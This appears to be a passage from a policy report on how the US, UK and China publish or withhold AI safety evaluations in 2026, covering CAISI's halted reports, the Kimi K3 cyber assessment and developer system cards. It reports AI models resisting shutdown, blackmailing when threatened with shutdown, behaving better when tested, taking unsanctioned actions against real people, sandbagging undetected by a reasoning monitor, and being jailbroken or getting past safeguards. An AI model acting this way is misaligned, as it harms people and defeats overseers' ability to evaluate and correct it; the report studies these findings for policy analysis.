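Some officials suspected that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over model evaluation, and were upset because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. White House officials had also told CAISI to take down its May announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The announcement contained no test results that could have helped an attacker, so a struggle over who runs the testing explains its removal better than fear of misuse.

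OpenAI took CAISI's side and called for it to have more resources and responsibilities. Developers had a practical reason to prefer CAISI to security officials, who might slow the release of a model they judged risky. But OpenAI could want a strong testing office without wanting it to publish what it found in OpenAI's models.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected to the halt in a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He asked them to allow CAISI's research to be published "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). His office's press release four days later, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), made the request sound firmer.

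Budd praised the NSA's expertise and agreed that the government had to secure critical systems. His main example of useful publication was CAISI's work on Chinese models, which had helped businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". He also argued that open findings help other researchers, but he didn't ask CAISI to publish the flaws it finds in American models. If the administration had allowed only the kinds of publication he gave as examples, CAISI would have resumed publishing selectively.

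### Whether the halt covered Chinese models, and whether it still stands

The Journal described the halt as applying to all of CAISI's model assessments, whatever the developer's country. Budd evidently understood it that way, since he feared losing the reports on Chinese models. But his letter cites the Journal's story as its source, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, took a similar view. He complained in a letter to the Commerce Department on 13 August that CAISI's results on how Chinese models manipulate content "are no longer being published". The letter also cites the Kimi K3 assessment, which CAISI had helped publish three weeks earlier.

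Most likely, the halt covered every country's models and someone in the administration allowed an exception. Officials might instead have narrowed the instruction after June. They might also have seen little point in blocking a joint report, since the White House has no authority over UK AISI, which could have published its own results. No public records show who approved the assessment or why. CAISI is known to have issued two reports on named models after the V4 evaluation, on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and both models are Chinese.

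The halt was supposed to last while agencies carried out the order, but it continued for at least three months after their main deadline of 1 August. On 8 November, the Associated Press reported in a story carried by ABC News that the center "has stopped publishing its research" and had no permanent leader. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's leadership to report informally to one of its offices. No reversal has become public since, so the halt was probably still in effect in December 2026.

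### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until the start of August to design the voluntary framework. On 4 August, Axios reported that the White House would not release it. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute wrote in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (2026) that the public won't learn which companies the framework covers, which ones the government has invited, what criteria the evaluators use, or which "trusted partners" get early access.

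Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act and sued for them. The government responded with 132 pages, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, was astonished that the reply came so promptly but said the pages revealed the framework only "very partly".

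The public therefore knows from the order that the government will test some models, but not which capabilities would lead the NSA to treat a model as dangerous. A hospital can't tell whether its supplier's newest model fell just below the threshold or far below it, or whether the government tested it at all.

### The case for secrecy

The White House gave the Journal no reason for stopping CAISI's reports, so the case for stopping them has to come from the order itself, officials' reported concerns, and points that some critics concede.

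Gizmodo reports that the instruction to CAISI came amid concern that advanced AI models could help with cyber attacks or biological weapons. Much of that concern is about Anthropic's Mythos. The company at first gave Mythos only to a limited group of companies and organizations so they could look for security flaws. Mythos Preview scored well ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build browser exploits.

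If a model can find flaws faster than software companies can fix them, a few weeks' head start is valuable to defenders. To use that time, the order sets up a clearinghouse to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate the distribution of patches. It also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure while keeping the country ahead in AI.

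Detailed results could undermine this by helping attackers plan. If an evaluation shows that a model reliably breaks into web browsers but nearly always fails against routers, a criminal group could use the model for browsers and hire a human specialist for routers. The overall score would help the group much less, since it doesn't show where the model is strong.

The tests may also be sensitive. ExploitBench uses flaws that are already public, but the NSA could build a more realistic test from unpatched flaws it has found, and then even a list of the tasks would be dangerous. The order doesn't specify whether the NSA will do this, but such a test would be a good reason to put the NSA in charge and keep the tasks secret.

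If the threshold were published, developers would know exactly which tasks decide whether a model counts as covered, and could train a model to fail a few of them to avoid the extra scrutiny. Foreign governments could also learn from precise scores how much help American agencies can expect from these models, and might speed up their own work in response.

Together, these are good reasons to hide test questions and detailed breakdowns, and to withhold results on unreleased models at least until defenders have had time to prepare. But they don't justify stopping everything CAISI publishes. A refusal rate for a chatbot already on sale doesn't reveal an unpatched flaw, and neither does a finding about a model's price or its answers on Chinese history. CAISI was already avoiding much of the risk by publishing percentages but not its harmful questions.

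### The objections

Londoño accepts that the government should classify details that could help someone carry out an attack, but he wants the restrictions to be narrow. He sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the evaluation criteria. The worry about gaming justifies withholding only the exact tasks and cutoff. The government could still publish the subjects its tests cover.

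His central argument is that the point of evaluating a model is to build trust. An independent evaluation gives the public a second opinion on whether a developer's safety claims are sound. If something later goes wrong, it also lets a company that uses the model tell whether the company made a mistake or the model had a problem nobody could have foreseen. The public and most of the model's users get neither benefit from a secret evaluation.

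Londoño convincingly explains what the public loses, but he goes too far when he concludes that the framework fails at its most basic objective and that a framework this opaque is worse than none. The order's stated aim is to defend computer systems, and secret testing can help with that. If the NSA finds that a model can break into the software that runs water pumps, and the manufacturer fixes the software before the model's release, everyone who drinks the water is safer, even if they never hear about the test.

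His argument about favoritism is stronger. When the government approves a model by secret criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the model was safe, the evaluators missed something, or the White House favored the company. They have the same problem when the government blocks a model.

By July 2026, the Commerce Department had blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models through export controls, and the administration had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer describes the Anthropic decision as the outcome of a contest for influence among people close to the president. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but the results apparently made little difference. If CAISI had published them, readers could have compared the decision with the evidence.

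Londoño also asks whether a developer that makes a false safety claim would still be liable for the damage if the government had approved its model. The order doesn't settle this. It states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, but a company that has seen the government block a competitor's model may not feel that the testing is voluntary.

Other critics fear that officials could alter or mute the center's results to please the technology industry, the Associated Press reports. Caroline Siegel Singh, of the Federation of American Scientists, wants nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts to carry out policy in this area. Others told the AP that working closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. That is plausible for such a small office, but more money wouldn't restore the public reports.

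### What the Kimi K3 assessment found

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Moonshot claimed that K3 performed about as well as the best American models, including Anthropic's Fable. On 17 July, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), a headline that reflects the alarm in Washington.

UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July and updated it on 12 August. It covers only cyber abilities. K3 did better than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks, and much worse than the leading American models. The exact ExploitBench percentages here come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*:

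| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% on average |
| Exploits that ran code of the attacker's choice, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 earned nearly a third of the points on ExploitBench but never reached the final stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. Since it had no successes in 41 tasks, its true success rate on similar tasks could be as high as about 7%. That is still far below the American models, which succeeded on about half.

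The network attack, called The Last Ones, takes place in a simulated company with about 20 machines on four connected networks. The model starts with access to the network and has to work through 32 steps, which the institutes estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institutes gave K3 ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens.

K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts and averaged 17 steps across all ten. If the completed attempt reached step 32, the other nine averaged about 15. Four closed models had completed the attack in earlier tests, and the best two did so in six and seven of their ten attempts.

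Even one success in ten attempts is worrying, because if K3's true success rate is 10%, an attacker who tries ten similar companies has about a 65% chance of completing the attack on at least one. But one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

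The simulation is easier than a real attack because it has no defenders, its alarms have no consequences, and its designers built in a route for the attacker to find. The token limit makes it harder, because a patient attacker could pay for more tokens and K3 might then get further.

### How far behind K3 was

The institutes ran only a few tests on K3. They estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, while their estimates for other models use more tasks in more areas. ExploitBench scores also seem to vary a little between reports. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's separate assessment and 24.4% in this one. That three-point difference is small compared with the 44-point gap between K3 and the American average, but it is more than a third of K3's lead over GLM-5.2. K3 also got six steps further on average in the simulated attack, which makes that lead more believable.

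In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire says the assessment puts K3 closer to six months behind American models in cyber capabilities. The assessment's text gives no figure in months, so he may have read this off its chart of both countries' progress. The estimate is plausible, since The Decoder reports that UK AISI had earlier put open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

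If the lag stays at about six months, as it was for K3, then by early 2027 anyone will be able to download a model as capable as the leading American models were in July 2026. Defenders have some time to prepare, but not much.

The Decoder suggests that K3 lagged in hacking because Moonshot had trained it on an American model's answers, a practice known as distillation. Kratsios had accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Fable's answers would see few good examples of hacking. This could explain why K3 did better on general benchmarks than in hacking. But the Chinese models that CAISI tested in 2025 were already relatively weak in hacking and strong in mathematics, so K3's results are only weak evidence for the accusation. Semafor notes that some AI experts doubted the accusation.

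### Safeguards on one side only

The institutes found that K3's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting" to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. They gave no refusal rate and reported no tests of jailbreaking or agent hijacking. K3 might still refuse openly malicious requests, as GLM-5.2 mostly did.

The institutes tested the American models with their outer filters switched off so that refusals wouldn't lower the capability scores. But a criminal choosing between K3 and an American model would get the American model with its filters on, and it might refuse a request that K3, though less capable, would attempt.

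The assessment mentions that the public versions of the American models have their safeguards enabled, but the institutes published results on how well the safeguards work only for K3. A reader could easily come away thinking that the institutes had found K3's safeguards weak and the American ones strong.

This fits the prediction that safeguard findings about domestic models will be the hardest to find, while capability scores appear where they make those models look good. The way the news was received also fits, since Shen (2026) wrote in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the results challenged Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese models. Publication had a clearly positive strategic effect, S, for an administration facing headlines about a lost lead.

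The assessment also gave the public a real warning, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. Companies learned that a model that could occasionally complete a network attack would soon be available to everyone. An official who gave no weight to S might well also have published the assessment, but would have had much more trouble explaining why the same office published nothing about how often the American models' filters fail.

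### American models without names

In its May evaluation of V4 Pro, CAISI named its American reference models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, and gave their scores. The Kimi K3 assessment gives an average score for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them or specifying how many were averaged.

This makes the results less useful. A security team can't tell whether the model its own programmers use can build working exploits for half of the Chrome flaws, or whether a competing model accounted for most of the successes. If one model had succeeded on 35 tasks and another on five, the average would still have been 20. Outside researchers can run K3 on ExploitBench and check its score, but they don't know which American models to test for comparison.

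No public evidence shows that the June order, with its secret assessments and nondisclosure terms, is why the American models went unnamed. CAISI still named GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in its GLM-5.2 assessment, which came after the V4 evaluation. The developers may have asked for anonymity in return for providing versions without filters. The two institutes may also have disagreed about what to disclose and settled on an average, or left out the names in a hurry to publish before Moonshot released the weights. UK AISI has no general rule against naming American models, since it names them in its own reports.

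Whatever the reason, the average suits a government that wants to promote its industry without embarrassing any company. The public learns that American AI is far ahead, and no developer has to answer for building the model that is best at breaking into computers.

### What the comparison reveals

To show how far K3 lagged behind American models, the institutes had to disclose how capable those models were. According to their figures, the leading American models can turn about half of a set of recent flaws in Chrome's engine into exploits that run any code the attacker wants. They can also complete most of an attack that would take an expert 20 hours. CAISI published these findings while, by all accounts, the White House was trying to stop it from publishing model assessments.

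A foreign intelligence analyst could also find signs of rapid American progress by comparing the two assessments, which are both on public web pages. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, the highest of the three ExploitBench scores quoted earlier was Mythos Preview's 57.2%. In the K3 assessment, the American average was 76.2%, 19 points higher. GLM-5.2's own score rose by three points between the assessments, so changes in the test may explain some of the difference, but most of it remains.

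Publishing only the gap between K3 and the American models would have hidden little about the American scores, because K3's weights and the ExploitBench test are both public. If the institutes had written that K3 trailed the best American models by 44 points, anyone could have downloaded K3, run the test, found a score of about 32%, and added 44 points to get the best American score.

A government could avoid this by using only private tests, or by saying vaguely that the rival is "significantly below" its own models, but readers would then have to take the comparison on trust. It could also publish the rival's score alone. But without another score to compare it with, a score of 32% would not have calmed people who feared that China had caught up.

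The same comparison reveals nothing about the American models' safeguards, because the institutes tested those models with the filters off. A reader can estimate how much damage the models could do if misused, but not how hard it would be to misuse them.

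## What Chinese authorities publish about American and Chinese models

Chinese authorities warn the public about American AI products. The warnings that have drawn attention concern software flaws, and none measures what an American model can do or how easily a user can jailbreak it. Chinese state institutes also publish bad results about Chinese models, usually without naming the models.

### Warnings about American software

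On 8 July 2026, a vulnerability database belonging to China's industry ministry warned that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, contained a "security backdoor". TechNews' *稱 Claude Code 藏後門，工信部公告建議中國使用者解除安裝* (2026) gives the database's English name as the Common Network-product Vulnerability DataBase, part of what the state press calls the National Vulnerability Database (NVDB). According to Global Times' *China issues warning over backdoor security risks in Anthropic's AI coding tool*, the notice covers versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196, which may send a user's region and identity identifiers to remote servers without consent. The NVDB advised Chinese organisations to check their machines immediately and either uninstall these versions or upgrade to one without the backdoor code.

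The NVDB claimed to have detected the problem, but CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* reports that the allegations had appeared in specialist tech media a week earlier. Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar had already responded on X, calling the feature an experiment, begun in March, to stop unauthorized resellers and protect against distillation. He expected the next day's release to remove it. The state newspaper Global Times left out his explanation.

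Shihipar acknowledged the feature, which makes the main allegation believable. But "backdoor" overstates it, because the word usually means a hidden way into a computer and the notice describes data leaving one. Neither news report mentions how the NVDB tested the tool or any recorded traffic that outsiders could use to check the claim.

The warning is also poor evidence of bias. A fixed version was available, so publishing the warning gave attackers little help, and users of older versions could protect themselves by updating. An official who gave no weight to the national interest, S, would probably have published it too. A better test would be to check whether the NVDB used the same language about a similar feature in a Chinese programming tool.

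Another Chinese database, CNNVD, which Western researchers link to the Ministry of State Security, had listed a more ordinary flaw in Claude Code that February. Versions before 2.0.72 misread certain commands, so the tool could run an untrusted command without the user's confirmation. A copy of the entry, *CNNVD-202602-245 Information* (2026), rates the flaw as high severity and cites the advisory in which Anthropic had already disclosed it.

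China's national cybersecurity notification centre has also warned about Ollama, an American program for running downloaded models. According to *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026), a report on AI safety governance from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), Ollama opens a network port by default and doesn't require a login when someone uses it to run DeepSeek privately. A stranger could then steal sensitive information, feed the system false information or make it unavailable. Anyone with a copy of Ollama could check these defaults, and the warning protects people who run a Chinese model.

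The coverage of these notices doesn't mention any official Chinese evaluation of an American model comparable to CAISI's work on DeepSeek. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because the coverage doesn't survey statements from the Ministry of State Security, the foreign ministry or the national computer emergency response team, CNCERT. The known notices are much narrower than CAISI's reports. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, completed on the day of the Claude Code warning, included benchmark scores and refusal results (CAISI, 2026).

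### American models in Chinese research

CAICT's January 2026 report describes serious failings in several American models. OpenAI's o3 refused to shut down in seven of 100 tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 84% of runs of a test in which it was about to be shut down. CAICT also cites a Tsinghua University study that classified 46.6% of the Chinese vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT models as polluted, which suggests that their training data contained a lot of junk.

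CAICT doesn't name the models it tested. It reports that language models hallucinate, or make things up, in more than 10% of their outputs, and models that also handle other media in more than 30%. It also warns that some models behave more safely when being tested, but describes them only as agents with memory and reasoning models with 32 to 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek's R1 has a 671-billion-parameter version, so an informed reader could guess that it was among them. Most readers would remember only the American models named in this part of the report.

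This looks like the American pattern in reverse, but it may be because American developers and researchers publish more about their models' failures. Any collection of published failures would then contain mostly American examples. The o3 result came from Palisade Research, an American non-profit, and Anthropic itself published the blackmail result. A difference in publishing doesn't explain why CAICT left the names out of its own hallucination results.

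The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which has state backing, tested about 20 Chinese and Western models and published the results together in a study of roughly 100 pages. Import AI's *LLM bias; China cares about the same safety risks as us* found the study's concerns and results similar to those of Western researchers. The study shows that Chinese researchers with state support can publish on hazards in domestic models and can test at least some Western ones, though it is not an official warning.

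### Bad results without names

CAICT began publishing its AI safety tests in April 2024 and releases new results every quarter. It does not publicly attribute the scores to companies, according to *Abandoned?* in ChinAI, political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter on Chinese AI.

In July 2025, CAICT released safety results for 15 models used for programming. Two came from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, and four from Zhipu, now called Z.ai. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT rated two of the 15 high risk, nine medium, three low and one controllable, and that most of the published results are anonymous.

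The public could therefore learn that 11 of the 15 models posed at least a medium risk, a more damaging finding about domestic models than any CAISI has published under its current name. But the ratings are anonymous, so a company choosing a programming assistant can't use them to avoid the two high-risk models. Anonymity also casts more suspicion on developers with more models in the test. Alibaba made nine of the 15, so if the two high-risk ratings were equally likely to belong to any of the models, there would be an 86% chance that at least one was Alibaba's.

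CAICT also reported that harmful output from an unnamed Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% when testers tried to manipulate it. Like NIST's ratios for DeepSeek, this figure doesn't show how often the model failed. The rate could have risen from 1% to 3% or from 30% to 90%.

ChinAI describes two exceptions, both involving DeepSeek's R1. CAICT and Ant Group found that 6% of the model's reasoning processes involved sensitive categories of content, which they called a new type of content security risk. Ant Group is an affiliate of Alibaba, which competes with DeepSeek, so the figure should be treated with some caution.

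The other result came from researchers at Peking University, a public university. They found that a short question about paths in a tree (a structure used in computer science) or a string of random characters could make R1 reason without stopping. An attacker might use this to waste a company's computing power. CAICT included the finding in one of its reports, so official bodies do sometimes publicize a specific weakness in a well-known Chinese model.

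CAICT invited Chinese companies to register their models for its 2026 tests. It planned to run the tests in June and July, then issue certificates and publicize the results. If developers who expect to do badly don't register, the published results would make Chinese models look safer than they are. Buyers can partly correct for this by asking why a supplier has no certificate, as in Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning about silence. But they can't tell whether the supplier failed the test or never took it.

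The industry ministry is also building a safety benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported on 13 July that the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre was recruiting companies and experts to help. The benchmark will cover 31 risks and measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Testers will use automated methods with human oversight to check for hallucinations, data leaks and jailbreaks.

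These are mostly findings about safeguards and reliability. The six headings don't include hacking ability, which the American executive order makes secret. The centre could therefore publish its full benchmark results and the refusal rates for named models without revealing how well a Chinese model can break into a network.

### What stays with regulators

Chinese regulators receive far more safety information than they publish. CAICT advises companies to complete a security assessment and filing before they launch a generative AI service. Newer rules on humanlike chatbots, enforceable since 15 July 2026, require platforms whose chatbots have more than 100,000 monthly users to submit a security assessment to the local internet regulator, according to *AI Under Heaven*, a newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. Shanghai's regulator has already shut down 14,000 humanlike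 chatbots.

Chinese authorities publish a list of registered AI services, but not the assessments behind the registrations. By mid-2025, China's algorithm registry listed 3,739 generative AI tools, and the analyst Kendra Schaefer noted that the United States has no comparable list. The registry is useful for finding out which services exist, but a school choosing a homework assistant can't tell from it which products are easy to jailbreak.

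Companies must also report incidents, though a company can be accountable to officials while the public learns very little. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, gave every Chinese company in one edition of its index a D. But its reviewers said China's binding rules on incident reporting and content labels give these firms stronger baseline accountability than Western firms on some measures, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*.

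The government describes hazards in general terms. In September 2026, a national standards committee published a new version of China's AI safety governance framework. It warns that models might take permissions or resources without authorization, get around safeguards, deceive evaluators and hide their abilities. Such warnings help developers decide what to look for, but a hospital can't tell from them whether its model behaves this way.

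### What Chinese developers publish themselves

The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results for the 857 models it counted from nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found results that it could match to a specific model for 31 of them (3.6%). Nine models (1.1%) had a result available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models, The Indian Express reports.

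These figures measure what companies publish, not what the state publishes or how much testing anyone does. SemiAnalysis counted results on harmful output, jailbreaking, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities, but not general claims that a developer had tested a model. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek, which says it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks. That may well be true, but readers can't check results the company hasn't published.

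The counting method lowers the percentage somewhat. SemiAnalysis didn't count a result for a main model toward its other sizes and versions, so a developer that tested one model and released it in ten sizes would get credit for one release out of ten. The total also includes 116 research models. Even if all 31 results were for the 741 product models, the rate would rise only to 4.2%. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies on safety, because the companies name and count their versions differently.

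The study gives no matching figure for American developers, so it can't show how much the countries differ. American companies have published safety reports for some major releases, but they also release minor models and variants. The more useful finding may be that, according to SemiAnalysis, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests spanning cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

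Some Chinese companies have published unfavourable findings about their own models. DeepSeek's technical papers report a jailbreak rate up to three times as high as those of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* in Lingua Sinica, a China Media Project newsletter. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would delay releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026).

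Z.ai's warning gave defenders two weeks' notice. The company also had a commercial reason to publish it, because it indicated to customers that the model was nearly as capable as its American competitors. DeepSeek's jailbreak rate is the stronger counterexample because it makes the company's product look worse than its rivals'.

### Who may publish, and what outsiders can test

In the United States, one office does most of the public testing, so a single White House instruction could stop most official reports. China divides testing among ministry institutes, universities and state-backed laboratories. In February 2025 it launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as its counterpart to the British and American institutes, but Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the association mainly represented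 China abroad and didn't appear set up to test frontier models. Dividing the testing gives findings more routes to the public, though all the testing bodies depend on the government in some way. CAICT also works closely with the industry it tests, and thanks Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu for their help with its January report.

Chinese law restricts independent researchers more than the American order does. Rules from 2021 on flaws in network products generally forbid publishing a flaw before the vendor has a fix, unless the person publishing it first consults the vendor and notifies the authorities. The rules also forbid passing unpublished details to foreigners other than the vendor. It is unclear whether regulators would treat a jailbreak as such a flaw. The American order covers the government's cyber tests and developers that share models with the government, so a university researcher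 in the United States can publish a jailbreak without asking officials.

China's state secrets law may also be broader than the American order, which classifies only cyber tests. Since a 2024 revision, the law has covered "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do some harm if leaked. A regulator could probably fit many unflattering safety assessments into that category.

Foreigners can learn much of what Chinese authorities don't publish by testing the models themselves. Many Chinese companies release their models' weights, and even their online services can be easy to test. The China Media Project got instructions for making drugs, poisons and explosives from DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max, using a simple jailbreak that OpenAI had blocked long before. ASPI reports that UK AISI could get past DeepSeek's cybersecurity safeguards just by asking again.

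American closed models are harder to test from outside. When the China Media Project tried one of its prompts on OpenAI's models, OpenAI terminated the project's accounts, which is a good sign for OpenAI's safeguards. Anthropic blocks users in China, although some get through with VPNs or resellers. A Chinese institute therefore couldn't easily match CAISI's tests of American models with their filters off. It could download and test OpenAI's gpt-oss, so poor access wouldn't explain a failure to publish anything about that model.

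Outsiders' access to Chinese models could also shrink. ASPI notes that Alibaba kept Qwen-3.7 closed before announcing an open Qwen-3.8, and that Reuters has reported talks among China's leaders about restricting foreign access to some AI products. In July 2026, Xi Jinping endorsed "open source and openness", a slogan vague enough that companies could still keep their best models closed. If they do, foreign testers will have only the access that developers give them.

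## Whether secrecy held in 2026: foreign governments, developers and incidents

The White House could stop CAISI from publishing, but it could not stop the British government, American developers or the companies that AI agents broke into. All three groups disclosed hazards in American models during 2026, and some of the disclosures were more alarming than anything CAISI had published about a Chinese model. Attack methods and the abilities of unreleased models were much easier to keep secret.

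### Six testers and one secret

Suppose n testers examine a model that is on sale worldwide, and each has a chance p of publishing a particular finding within a year. If they decide independently, the finding stays secret for the year with probability

(1 − p)^n.

If six testers each have an independent 20% chance of disclosing a hazard in a given year, the chance that it stays secret for the year is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Over two years, that chance falls to about 7%. A government that silences its own testing office removes only one of the six testers, which raises the one-year chance of secrecy from 26% to about 33%.

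But testers of closed models don't decide independently whether to disclose their findings, because they get their access from the same developer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the company's flagship model on 3 September, includes findings from UK AISI and four private testers (Apollo Research, Gray Swan, Irregular and SecureBio). A developer that wanted to withhold such findings could try to silence all five testers at once.

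Suppose a developer silences everyone in half of all cases, and in the other half each of six testers has a 40% chance of publishing. Each tester's overall chance of publishing is still 20%, but the chance that the secret holds is ½ + ½ × 0.6⁶, or 52%, twice the original figure.

The number of testers also depends on the finding. Few testers get access to a closed model with its filters off. If only two of the six do, a finding about the model's full abilities has a 64% chance of staying secret. But any customer could find a weak safeguard in a public product. If 1,000 customers look and each has a 0.5% chance of finding and publishing it, the chance that it stays secret for the year is less than 1%.

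Finally, some testers are much more eager to publish than others, and one eager tester affects secrecy more than several reluctant ones. If one tester has a 90% chance of publishing and five have a 5% chance each, the average is about 19%, close to the original 20%, but the finding stays secret only 8% of the time. In 2026, the British government and the developers were both eager to publish.

### What Britain published about American models

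Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published that month, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first model to finish The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company network that the institutes later used on Kimi K3. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

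These were UK AISI's main publications on hazards in named American models in 2026:

| When | Model | Headline finding |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | Finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts |
| About the start of May | GPT-5.5 | Second model to finish one of the simulated attacks |
| 13 May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 |
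| Between late July and late September | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during a test |
| 28 September | GPT-6 Astra | Carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models |

The May figures for Mythos Preview come from Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. They show that a reassuring finding can become outdated within a month. In April, UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview had failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned that the failure did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office computers along the way. A newer version completed the simulation a month later.

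UK AISI also could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company, because the simulated networks AISI used are easier targets. But the model was still improving when it reached the token limit, so it might have got further with a higher one.

It is unclear whether UK AISI needed the developers' consent to publish. The institute had early access to Mythos Preview, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, and describes itself as a "trusted testing partner" that can switch off developers' filters. An agreement granting such access could easily include terms on publication. A test through an ordinary customer account would not require negotiating special access.

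The order of publication is also ambiguous. OpenAI included UK AISI's main findings about Astra in its system card, and the institute published its own post 25 days later. UK AISI may have had to let the developer publish first, or it may have waited because it was still running follow-up experiments when the card came out. Whatever the terms were, the institute still published findings that embarrassed both companies.

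Washington is not publicly known to have objected to these reports. In September it reportedly asked to test new models before the British did. There is no public evidence that this request was a response to anything UK AISI had published. Washington can't censor the institute, but delaying its access to new models could leave it with less to publish in future.

Britain also had less reason than the United States to protect these companies. In the earlier rule for deciding what to publish, its S for an OpenAI or Anthropic model should be close to zero. Google DeepMind would be a better test of British impartiality because its headquarters are in London. UK AISI's list of posts up to late October includes reports devoted to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but none to a Google model. This is weak evidence of favouritism, since the institute may have concentrated on the models that were best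 at hacking.

### What developers disclosed about their own models

OpenAI announced in Astra's system card that the model was its first to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework. A model qualifies if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

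To test this, OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code for a widely used browser and for an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls a computer. They supervised the model but gave it no ideas or directions. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the released version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

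Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, reached a somewhat milder conclusion. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The two teams may have defined "hardened" differently. Because OpenAI disclosed both results, readers can see that the case for "Critical" depends partly on OpenAI's own experiments.

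A "Critical" rating also advertises the model, so OpenAI's decision to publish it is unsurprising. The company also published findings with less promotional value. It reported that Astra's written reasoning had become less useful for catching misbehaviour. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, and a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to hide its abilities, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

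If a model can hide its abilities from its developer, government officials testing it in secret may also underestimate it, and fewer outsiders can check a classified result. However, OpenAI saw this behaviour when it instructed Astra to underperform, so the finding is much weaker evidence that Astra would hide its abilities on its own than that it can.

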